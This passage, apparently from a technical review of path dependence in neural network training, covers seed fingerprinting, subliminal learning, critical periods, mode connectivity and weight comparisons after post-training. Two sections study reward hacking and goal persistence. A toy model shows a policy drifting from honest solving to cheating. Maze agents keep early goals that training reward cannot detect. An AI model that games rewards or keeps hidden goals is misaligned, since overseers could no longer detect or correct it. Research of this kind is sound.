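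The weight-decay clock has a similar threshold. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, raising the decay strength from 0.001 to 0.005 raises the clock from 0.94 to 4.7 and reduces the memory from 17.4 points to 0.9. In the two-weight model, decay multiplies the imbalance by e^(−2 × clock), so about 15% of the imbalance would remain at a clock of 0.94 and less than 0.01% at 4.7.

For Adam, the clock reaches about 94 in the main experiment, which agrees with the small spread. But the reasoning behind this clock is weaker, because it measures how quickly an adaptive optimizer can change a² − b², which can change without removing the influence of the starting weights. Idealized Adam, for example, still preserves a − b in the two-weight model. The training runs are better evidence that Adam removes this influence.

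The researchers present the clocks as a way to organize their results, not as a theorem about real networks. They tested the clocks by plotting how strongly accuracy depended on the starting scale against each one. The curves for five batch sizes roughly lined up for both SGD and Adam. The experiments only covered image classifiers on one small dataset, so the thresholds may not carry over to language models.

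### Why an untrained transformer already favors some tokens

Two networks with the same starting scale still start from different random weights. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked whether those particular weights have a detectable effect. They gave untrained transformers thousands of sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token each network ranked highest.

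In an untrained GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion weights, one token was the top prediction for 10.2% of sequences. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely to be the top prediction, each would be it for about 0.002% of sequences. A different seed produced a different top token, even though the researchers kept the token embeddings the same. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style network, where no token was the top prediction for more than 0.09% of sequences.

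The preference begins in the feedforward blocks. In the simplest case, ReLU, the outputs are never negative, so their average is above zero. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average output is about 0.40 and the average squared output is 0.5. The square of 0.40 is 0.16, which is 32% of 0.5, so about a third of the output vector's squared length is the same for every input. The rest depends on the input.

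Two inputs that enter the block at right angles leave it with a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32. Li and colleagues proved that the cosine keeps rising toward 1 as the number of these simplified blocks grows. With tanh, which treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the cosine between inputs that start at right angles stays at zero. GELU is also asymmetric, but only for inputs some distance from zero, and layer normalization spreads the inputs widely enough for the asymmetry to matter.

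Attention then strengthens the shared part. An untrained attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token it can use, so its output is close to a plain average. Averaging cancels the parts that differ between tokens and keeps the part they have in common. For T tokens, the cosine rises from 1/π to

T / (T + π − 1),

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. Without feedforward blocks, attention has no shared part to strengthen. In a 12-layer test, the average cosine between different inputs was 0.0001 with attention alone, 0.25 with feedforward blocks alone, and 0.46 with both.

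The last layer compares this shared direction with one row of random weights per token. The token whose row lies closest to the direction gets the highest score on average. This rule correctly predicted the favorite token in 76 of 100 untrained networks.

### Recognizing a model by its random seed

Training changes these preferences a great deal, since a useful language model can't keep predicting the same token. Li and colleagues therefore looked one step earlier, at the activations of the final hidden layer. They trained a network on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared its responses to random inputs before and after training. The correlations were small, but slightly higher than for a network that had started from a different seed. The two sets of correlations overlapped, so a single correlation would not identify a model's origin.

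Their lineage test, SeedPrint, combines many of these weak correlations:

1. Give both models the same random inputs, which are sequences of random vectors in place of token embeddings, and record the activations of the final hidden layer.
2. Average each model's activations over all the inputs. List the dimensions with the highest averages in each model, and keep those that appear on both lists.
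3. For each dimension kept, calculate Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Take the inputs two at a time and check whether both models give the higher activation to the same input. Tau is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on two tables of independent random numbers to get a null distribution. If the correlations between the models are significantly higher than these (p < 0.01), conclude that the models share a lineage.

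If two models agree on 52% of the pairs and disagree on 48%, tau is only 0.04, too small to notice in a single dimension. But if tau is consistently slightly above zero across many dimensions, chance becomes a poor explanation. A tiny p-value in this test means that some resemblance almost certainly exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the resemblance is.

Li and colleagues trained four small LLaMA-style models from different seeds on about 10 billion tokens each, with the same text in the same order. The test matched every trained model to its own starting weights, with p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0006. As a stricter control than random tables, they also tested trained models against the starting weights of other seeds. The test correctly found no match in any of the four pairs, with p-values from 0.035 to 0.43, but four pairs are too few to establish how often it would report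 a false match.

The trace also survived further training on different kinds of data. The researchers continued training one trained model on children's stories and, separately, on computer code. SeedPrint linked both resulting models to the original, and rejected models from another seed that had received the same further training. Four existing fingerprinting methods failed to link the code-trained model to the original.

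The largest tests used public descendants of LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's model with 7 billion weights. For a finance model fine-tuned on 5 million tokens, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴¹. For Code Llama, which Meta trained on 500 billion further tokens, it was 0.002. The resemblance was still detectable, but much closer to the cutoff. (The paper's text and its table disagree about one of the models in between: the text lists a Chinese model trained on 13 billion tokens, and the table lists a medical one trained on 48 billion.)

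These comparisons started from the finished LLaMA-2, not its random starting weights. They show that a base model remains recognizable after a lot of further training. But pretraining could have created the features that make it recognizable, so the comparisons don't extend the evidence for a trace of the seed beyond the small models trained on 10 billion tokens.

Fingerprints based on outputs can also give high similarity scores to models that share no weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 public models the same 250 prompts, used a late layer of each model to list its 20 most likely next tokens, and measured how much the lists overlapped. Models fine-tuned from a known base scored 0.39 with that base on average, and models with no documented relationship scored 0.22. But three models of different sizes from the Pythia family, which share training data but no weights, scored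 0.48 with each other. After a correction for tokens that are common regardless of prompt, the Pythia models scored 0.35 and the fine-tuned models 0.33.

Similar outputs can therefore reflect common structure that the data produced, so they don't prove that one model inherited anything from another. The method is still useful for narrowing a search. For five models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from public base models, it ranked the true base among 33 candidates, placing it first for one model and second for the other four.

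### How accuracy can forget the start while a trace remains

The image classifiers seem to lose the effect of their starting weights under a good training recipe, while the language models remain recognizable after 10 billion tokens. These results are compatible because the classifier experiment changes the scale of the starting weights and the language model experiment changes the random draw. The classifiers' memory score is averaged over ten seeds at each scale to remove the effect of the draw, so it would still be zero even if each seed left its own mark on the network.

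The experiments also measure different outcomes. Accuracy is a single number, so two classifiers can both reach 94.2% while misclassifying different images. SeedPrint tests for slight correlations across many activations, using random inputs that the model never had to handle well during training. A preference can survive on those inputs because correcting it would hardly lower the loss.

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three language models with 1 billion weights each on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, from different starting weights. They had the models write continuations of web pages, then trained a classifier to tell which model had written each text. The classifier was right 39.9% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies reached 38.0%.

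When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, the figure rose to 46.1%. Yet those three models were about equally capable, scoring between 51.4% and 52.2% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Someone using the models would hardly notice the differences in their writing.

Suzuki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1 trillion tokens and found that texts from models with different starting weights became harder to tell apart as training went on. A trace of the starting weights may last longer in the activations than in the outputs, because the loss acts directly on the outputs, but nobody has compared the two in the same models.

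### Attention sinks

The seed determines which token an untrained transformer favors. Other properties are the same for every seed, and Li and colleagues argue that one of them leads to the attention sink, a well-known pattern in trained models. Many attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. A common explanation is that a head's attention has to add up to 100%, so when a head has nothing useful to contribute, its attention has to go somewhere harmless.

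Li and colleagues traced the special role of the first token back to the start of training, when the token is already an outlier. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the output of an untrained head at position i is roughly the average of i random vectors. Averaging i independent numbers divides their variance by i, so the output at position 100 has a hundredth of the variance of the output at position 1.

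To test whether this matters, they trained small LLaMA-style models from scratch with a correction in every attention layer. One version of the correction multiplied the output at position i by √(i/T), where T is the maximum text length, which gives every position the same variance at the start of training. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 25% of its attention on average. After training, the ordinary model had many sinks and the corrected one had almost none. The corrected model also predicted text about as well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.0 on one benchmark, against 21.3 for the ordinary model.

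A second version multiplied the output by √i. This also removes the difference in variance, but it reduced the number of sinks without eliminating them. If the initial variance were the whole cause, both corrections should have worked equally well. The corrections also stayed in place throughout training, so they changed what the heads could learn as well as their starting state. The experiment therefore shows that a simple change to the architecture can prevent attention sinks. Isolating the role of the untrained state would require applying the correction at the start and then phasing it out.

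### Subliminal learning

The starting weights may also affect what one model can learn from another. In a typical experiment on subliminal learning, researchers prompt or fine-tune a "teacher" model to prefer owls, then have it write lists of numbers. They filter out everything except the numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the lists. The student then names owls as its favorite animal more often than before.

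Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, did not find it between models with different starting weights. They also gave a mathematical reason to expect this, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts. In a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, a teacher might start with weights (2, −3), and learning a trait might raise both by 1, to (3, −2). On an unrelated input, (1, 0.5), the teacher now outputs 2, while a student with the same starting weights outputs 0.5. To match the teacher, the student has to raise its output, so gradient descent increases both of its weights, just as learning the trait increased the teacher's.

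A student that starts from (4, −3) outputs 2.5 on the same input. It has to lower its output to match the teacher's, so both weights fall. The difference between its output and the teacher's comes mostly from its different starting weights, whereas the first student's difference came entirely from the trait.

The same argument works for larger networks if the changes are small. Let Δ be the change that the trait made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of how fast each output changes with each weight. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared error moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the trait, whatever the training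 inputs are, at least for the first small step. The argument doesn't show how far the student moves, or what happens when the two networks start from different weights.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also hold that teacher and student must share their starting weights. They suggest that a preference for owls changes the numbers a model generates through accidental connections in its weights, and that a student can decode those numbers only if it has the same connections. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. The noise should have weakened transfer if meaningful links between animals and numbers carried the preference.

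This is good evidence that accidental structure can carry a preference. But the teacher and student were always the same finished model, so they shared everything that model had learned as well as its random starting weights. We can't tell from this experiment which of the two mattered.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues separated the effects of shared starting weights from those of shared training data. They used small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, pairing teachers and students that shared starting weights, training data, both or neither. The released Pythia variants that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights actually had the same ones, so the researchers trained new models.

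For each pairing, they trained many students with different settings, along with control students that learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. They counted the students that were more likely than every control to name the target animal. Every pairing produced far more of these students than expected by chance.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
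|---|---|---|
| *Pythia* | | |
| The same finished model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| *OLMo* | | |
| The same finished model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer can occur without shared starting weights, but it is much stronger between copies of the same model. The last column overstates transfer in the weaker pairings because it leaves out all the students that failed to beat the controls. In Pythia, shared starting weights increase transfer whether or not the data order is also the same. In OLMo, they make no clear difference when the models were trained on different text. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures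 and can't share starting weights.

Part of the explanation may be that some of the signal is very simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these lists produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer between copies of the same model. A student can learn that some numbers are more common than others without sharing the teacher's accidental connections, but it still needs some link between those numbers and the animal. In OLMo, the random lists kept only 5 to 36% of the effect, so more of the signal depends on the order of the numbers or on the prompt.

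Related models may also have some of these links in common. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students often pick up a neighboring trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". A trait other than the teacher's gained the most in 75.3% of 900 evaluations, and similar groups of colors, cities and animals appeared in several model families. This is hard to explain if the links are purely accidental. But each student had the same base model as its teacher, so the study doesn't show that such groups help traits pass between different models.

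Tang and colleagues found stronger transfer between different models with another method, in which the student writes ordinary text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Every student they tested across the four Pythia pairings gained some of the preference, and copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. But this method exposes the student to the teacher's higher probability for "bear", even if the word never appears in the text. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, they removed animal names from the comparison. Almost nothing then passed from the smaller Pythia model they tested to the larger one, so most of that transfer had depended on the animal names and was not very subliminal.

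A shared start is also not enough for strong transfer. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with checkpoints from different points in Pythia's pretraining. The teacher and student were copies of the same checkpoint, so they shared their starting weights and every training step up to that point. Transfer was weak at the early checkpoints, even though the teachers had learned the preference almost perfectly, and it rose sharply only later in pretraining. The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up also developed at different times. After 85,000 steps, one model was already an effective teacher for its own later checkpoints but still a poor student.

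## Experiments that vary what a network learns first

A network's history includes its random start and the order of its training data. To test whether the order matters, researchers can train two copies of a network on the same material in different orders, for example with French first for one copy and English first for the other. They can also disturb only the first part of training, such as by blurring the images, and then train the disturbed network and a control on the same clean data. If the networks still differ at the end, the early phase had an effect that later training didn't remove.

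### Blurring the first images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) based the experimental design in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* on biology. Kittens that can't see with one eye early in life may never recover normal vision in that eye. Biologists call this early stage a critical period.

The researchers first trained an image classifier on blurred CIFAR-10 images. They shrank each 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroys fine detail. After a set number of epochs, they switched to the sharp originals and trained for 160 more, as many as the control received in total. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network did much worse than the control, with up to three times its error rate.

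In another experiment, the blur lasted only 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly. Blur that began later did little or no damage.

Networks recovered quickly from upside-down images and shuffled labels, with no lasting harm. Replacing the images with noise did some harm, but less than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. Lost training time therefore can't be the whole explanation. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns from blurred images to classify without fine detail, but learns nothing about images from noise.

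They also measured the Fisher information of each layer, which is higher when small changes to the layer's weights change the network's predictions more. In a normal network, it was highest in the middle layers. Blur shifted it toward the last layers, and when the blur lasted 100 epochs, the middle layers stayed underdeveloped after training switched to sharp images.

The falling learning rate might also explain the result. Training lowered the rate by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs it was below 5% of its starting value, and the sharp images may have arrived too late to change much. Achille and colleagues still found a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting rate. This control rules out the decline in the learning rate as the sole cause, but it doesn't rule out a low rate as the cause.

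### Why early learning can block later learning

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found similar effects in networks simple enough to analyze. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several tables of weights, with no nonlinear function in between. The model abx from the earlier examples is the smallest case.

One of their models adds the outputs of two separate pathways. In a minimal version, the output is a₁a₂x + b₁b₂x and the target is 10x. If we freeze the b weights near zero at the start of training, the a pathway learns the whole task alone. When we unfreeze the b weights, the error is already zero, so they receive no gradient and stay near zero.

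In the simulation, each pathway had four layers. Freezing one pathway for the first 150 epochs caused the other to learn all the features. A freeze that began at epoch 400 affected only the features that the network hadn't yet learned, and one that began at epoch 750 had almost no effect. The trained networks all computed the same function, so the early freeze had a lasting effect only on how the features were divided between the pathways.

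To see whether such differences can also harm performance, Kleinman and colleagues had networks fill in a 100 × 100 table from 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. The table had rank 5, which means that it was the sum of five simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers. The network represented the table as a product of D matrices. Starting from small weights, and for a given gradient, the strength σ of each pattern changes at a rate proportional to

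D × σ^(2 − 2/D).

With three matrices, a pattern of strength 1 changes about 460 times as fast as one of strength 0.01, so the network tends to learn a few strong patterns instead of many weak ones. This suits a table of rank 5, which is a combination of only five patterns.

Training first on a table of rank 10 can spoil this. By the time the task changes, the network may already have many strong patterns. It uses them to fit the 2,000 known entries of the new table and gets the rest wrong, even after 30,000 more epochs. Switching tasks within about the first 10,000 epochs, before many patterns had formed, avoided the problem, as did starting with a table of rank 2 or 5.

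The harm also disappeared when the network was trained on 3,000 or 4,000 entries. More entries leave fewer ways to fit the table, so the unneeded patterns cause errors and training removes them. As in the regression example, the early structure lasted only while it was consistent with the data.

### Restarting the learning rate

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with ResNet-18, which Achille and colleagues had also tested. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. Networks first trained on heavily pixelated images again ended with lower accuracy. But when Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the switch to clean images, the gap nearly closed.

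Networks recovered better when training restarted at a higher learning rate. Setting the rate to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs widened the gap, because the normal schedule would still have been at about 0.054 or 0.030, respectively.

Pawlak also tried a "warm start", in which the network trained first on 1,000 clean images and then on the full dataset. This reduced final accuracy more than the pixelated images did, but resetting the learning rate completely eliminated the drop in accuracy.

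Pawlak's result contradicts the claim by Achille and colleagues that networks could not overcome the damage "no matter how much additional training is performed". The networks first trained on blurred images had a structure that was hard to change at a low learning rate, so training for more epochs at that rate was a poor test of whether the damage was permanent.

The replication doesn't show that the restarted networks became the same as the controls. A small gap remained after the pixelated start, and Pawlak compared accuracy, not how the middle layers developed. A high learning rate may also overwrite useful things that a network learned early.

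Damage to part of the data can be harder to notice. When Pawlak corrupted the early images of only some classes, the final networks often confused those classes with the others, even when overall accuracy stayed high. Pawlak reports that restarting the learning rate helps less in this case, but doesn't say how much less.

### When do two copies of a network part ways?

Critical-period experiments damage the early data. A branching test instead uses normal data throughout and asks how long its random order continues to affect which solution the network reaches. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) sets out the procedure:

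1. Train a network to step k and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end, with the data in different random orders.
3. Mix the final weights W₁ and W₂ in different proportions, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, and measure the loss of each mixture as α goes from 0 to 1.
4. Find the barrier, which is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the same weighted average of the two final losses.

If the barrier is close to zero, the copies are "linearly connected", and the order of the data after step k did not affect which low-loss region they reached.

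Suppose the model abx has to learn 2x, with loss ½(ab − 2)². The solutions (a, b) = (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a midpoint of (1.5, 1.5), which gives 2.25x and a loss of about 0.03. But the midpoint of (2, 1) and (−2, −1) is (0, 0), which gives an output of zero and a loss of 2. All three solutions compute 2x, so a loss barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they compute different functions.

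In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) repeated the test with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The barrier fell rapidly as they moved the branching point later, and it disappeared while the branching point was still far from the end of training.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made the test more sensitive by removing the random differences. Both copies received the same data in the same order, and the only difference was a small change to one copy's weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the starting weights, produced a barrier.

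The results suggest that the copies learned different functions, even though they reached similar accuracy. Barriers can also appear between networks that learned the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so Kwok and colleagues rearranged the units to match the networks as closely as they could. The barriers remained, and the networks' internal activations differed more when the barriers were higher. A better matching method might still find a connection.

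Longer training doesn't always make a network more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint produced the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo when they fine-tuned it on math problems.

Even without a loss barrier, a network may be unlikely to move from one solution to another. Di Carlo and colleagues explain this with a valley whose floor is level but whose walls are steeper in the middle. The noise in SGD keeps pushing the network a little way up the walls. Where the walls are steeper, the same displacement raises the loss more, and on average this pushes the network toward the wider parts of the valley. If g is the steepness of the walls and g′ is how fast it changes along the valley, the average push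 is proportional to

−T × g′/g,

where T is the strength of the noise, roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The researchers call this an entropic barrier.

To test it, they found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks, placed new networks partway along them, and let SGD move the networks along the path. The networks drifted back to the ends, and drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. In the branching test, two copies that split too late to have a loss barrier between them could still have a rise in curvature between them. Crossing such a barrier is very unlikely but not impossible.

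Achille and colleagues found that blur-trained networks ended in more sharply curved regions. A higher learning rate adds noise, which could push those networks toward flatter regions. This may also help explain Pawlak's result.

### Goals that agents learn early

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) tested whether an agent's first goal survives training on a second. The agents were small networks that moved through 8 × 8 mazes and received a reward for reaching a particular object, such as a red cross. Some trained on only one goal, for 3 million steps, while others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million.

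The researchers tested what the agents had learned to pursue by putting them in mazes with two objects and recording which one they reached first. The tests covered 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The choices were mostly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also changed what the agent learned from the second. An agent that already pursued red objects and then trained on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

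Brown and Young's predictive method, latent policy gradients, reproduces this with a few numbers. Each color and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. In a simplified version, training raises the values of the goal's color and shape equally until they sum to a target, here 2.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
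| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After the first stage, the red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. The second stage only has to add 1 more, which it splits between red and cross. It does not change the value of diamonds.

The full method also allows for agents learning some features faster than others, and for training on one feature changing the value of another. Brown and Young used the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. The method predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, again excluding near-ties. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87.1%, and one that used only the last stage reached 77.3%, so the first stage mattered, but its position in the sequence added little. Order helped somewhat more in a harder test, in which the researchers fitted the method only to agents with one training stage and predicted the behavior of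 those with two. Including order lowered the prediction error there from 0.202 to 0.185.

The old goals may have survived because later training never penalized them. In the runs that showed persistence, each maze contained only the current goal, so an agent in its second stage never lost reward by preferring blue diamonds. The experiment shows that goals can persist when later training doesn't penalize them, but not that they would survive training aimed at removing them. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, so individual cases are less reliable than the averages.

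### Why the first success can decide the outcome

Reinforcement learning has another source of path dependence, because the network's own behavior determines which examples it learns from. Geodesic, a research group to which Young belongs, illustrates this with a model that uses softmax to choose among three actions. Training changes each action's score in proportion to

probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward).

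Suppose actions A and B both earn a reward of 1, C earns nothing, and the three have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The average reward is 0.3, so A's score rises in proportion to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and B's in proportion to 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. A was already twice as likely as B, and its lead grows even though both earn the same reward.

In practice, training uses a limited number of attempts, so luck can create the lead. If A and B each start at 0.1 and a group of four attempts contains one A and three Cs, A's score rises, C's falls and B's stays the same. A is then more likely to appear in the next group. Runs from the same starting point can therefore end with different behavior.

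An early lead doesn't last forever if another action earns more. Geodesic considers a model that can solve a task honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat for a reward of 1. If the honest solution starts at a probability of 0.1 and cheating at 0.01, the average reward is 0.09 and the honest solution's score at first rises almost eight times as fast as cheating's. But with enough training, the model switches to cheating. Geodesic says these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

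*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) varied how often a useful change of action appeared in pretraining. When the change made up 1 in 23 pretraining decisions, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups of attempts learned to make it. When it was rare, reinforcement learning strengthened the model's existing preference instead.

### How much does the path matter?

Training is path-dependent if changes to its course affect how the finished model behaves. If path dependence is strong, a developer could check a model for dangerous goals halfway through training and expect the result to remain valid. If it is weak, later training could undo both dangerous goals and early attempts to remove them, but small differences between two companies' training procedures would matter less.

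The best evidence for strong path dependence is that changing one starting weight can lead a network to a different solution, and that predictions of the maze agents' choices were about ten percentage points worse without the first stage. Other results are evidence against it. Image classifiers with very different starting scales reached the same accuracy under a good training recipe, Pawlak almost eliminated the effect of a bad start by changing the learning rate, and four small language models with different seeds developed the same large-scale layout.

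Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments measure different things. The image experiments mostly compare accuracy on the kind of data the network trained on, where the loss penalizes any difference that causes errors. The maze experiment tests choices that the agents never had to make during training. An agent can reach its red cross reliably whether or not it also prefers blue diamonds, so the earlier goal can't be detected from its training reward. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two models will behave alike in new situations. A barrier between two sets of weights is also weak evidence that they will behave differently in any way that matters.

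The results fit a narrower claim better than either general position: early learning has a lasting effect mainly when later data and rewards leave several solutions equally good. When later training favors one solution, the early effect can still last a long time if the learning rate is low or the better behavior rarely appears.

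## Comparing weights before and after post-training

A developer who has both a base model and its post-trained version can compare their weights without repeating any training. The raw difference is hard to interpret because it is millions of small numbers per layer. Researchers therefore break each weight matrix into directions and check which ones changed.

### A weight matrix as a list of directions

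A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites it as a list of separate channels. Each channel has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, which is called a singular value. The matrix measures the input along each input direction, multiplies the result by the strength, and moves the output that far along the output direction:

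Wx = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Here the v's are the input directions, the u's are the output directions, and the σ's are the strengths, ordered from largest to smallest. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions.

For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0) turns (1, 0) into (0, 3), and (0, 1) into (1, 0). Its first channel has input direction (1, 0), output direction (0, 1) and strength 3. Its second channel has input direction (0, 1), output direction (1, 0) and strength 1. For the input (2, 5), the channels contribute (0, 6) and (5, 0), so the output is (5, 6).

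A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 4,096 channels, and the strongest are called the leading channels. Comparing them rank by rank before and after post-training can be misleading. If the two strongest channels have strengths 5.00 and 4.99, an update that raises the second to 5.01 swaps their ranks. The old and new first directions then have a cosine of 0, even though neither direction moved.

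Principal angles avoid this problem by comparing whole subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions at right angles to the pairs already found. A floor and a ramp with a slope of 10 degrees share the horizontal line across the ramp, so their principal angles are 0 and 10 degrees. If the columns of the matrices U₀ and U₁ are two sets of k leading directions, the singular values of U₀ᵀU₁ are the cosines of the principal angles.

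A full comparison of two checkpoints has these steps:

1. Choose the reference point. If a model went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, comparing the final model with the base model mixes the effects of both.
2. Subtract the earlier weights from the later ones to get the update, and record its size.
3. Apply SVD to both versions of each matrix and compare the singular values.
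4. Choose how many leading channels to keep, and find the principal angles for their input directions and for their output directions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a control update of the same size.
6. Swap parts between the two models and test whether their abilities change.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly on math and programming tasks with automatic checks. They used SVD on three sets of models. The first was an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The second was a 1.5-billion-weight model trained with more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The third was a pair of models with similar math scores, trained from the same 14-billion-weight base, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other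 with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning left the singular values almost identical and rotated the leading subspaces only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The same small changes seen with reinforcement learning also appeared in models trained to use tools and in models trained on human preferences.

Zhu and colleagues also counted the weights whose 16-bit values stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92%. As in Singh's robot models, rounding explains much of this. Raising the learning rate caused most of the unchanged weights to change.

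Rounding also complicates their claim that reinforcement learning avoids "principal weights". They identified these weights by rebuilding each base matrix from its leading channels and marking the largest entries. Reinforcement learning visibly changed fewer of them than chance would predict, and more of the weights that were already close to zero. But the larger a weight is, the larger an update rounding can hide, and principal weights tend to be large. The researchers respond that the training program adds up its updates in 32-bit precision, so rounding can only amplify a real preference. But they measured the changes by comparing 16-bit snapshots, where equal updates to large and small weights would look unequal.

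The same problem affects their comparison of five reinforcement learning runs from one model. In one attention matrix, two runs had both changed, on average, 58% of the positions that at least one of them had changed. The figure would be 43% if each run had changed positions at random. But small weights are more likely to show a change in every run, which would raise the overlap even if the runs had nothing else in common.

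Two further experiments tested more directly what determines the positions of the updates. In one, the researchers rotated or reordered parts of some attention layers without changing what the model computed. In those layers, the positions of the updates then matched those from an ordinary run only as often as expected by chance, while the other layers still matched. This links the positions to the layout of the base model's weights. However, reordering would move the updates regardless of what determined their positions, so the result doesn't show that the leading directions determine them.

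In the other experiment, reinforcement learning could change only certain weights. Training only the principal weights worked worst, while training the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed normal training. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't need the principal weights, although rounding may also hold back a run that can change only large weights.

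### How much turning should we expect?

A small angle may simply mean that the update was small. Suppose that the last channel we keep has strength 10 and the first one we leave out has strength 6. Suppose also that the update's largest singular value is 0.1, so it can move the output by at most 0.1 for an input of length 1. Wedin's theorem, a standard result about matrices, then limits the sine of the largest principal angle to

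size of update / (gap − size of update) = 0.1 / (4 − 0.1) ≈ 0.026.

The leading subspace therefore can't turn by more than about 1.5 degrees, whatever direction the update takes, so measuring an angle of 1 degree in this layer wouldn't show that training had avoided the leading directions. Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a version of this theorem to derive the small rotation from the small size of each step. They argue that reinforcement learning keeps each step small because the model learns from its own outputs.

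An update ten times as large could turn the same subspace by up to 19.5 degrees. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that updates from supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) were 10 to 100 times as large as those from reinforcement learning. Much of the contrast in principal angles could come from this difference in size.

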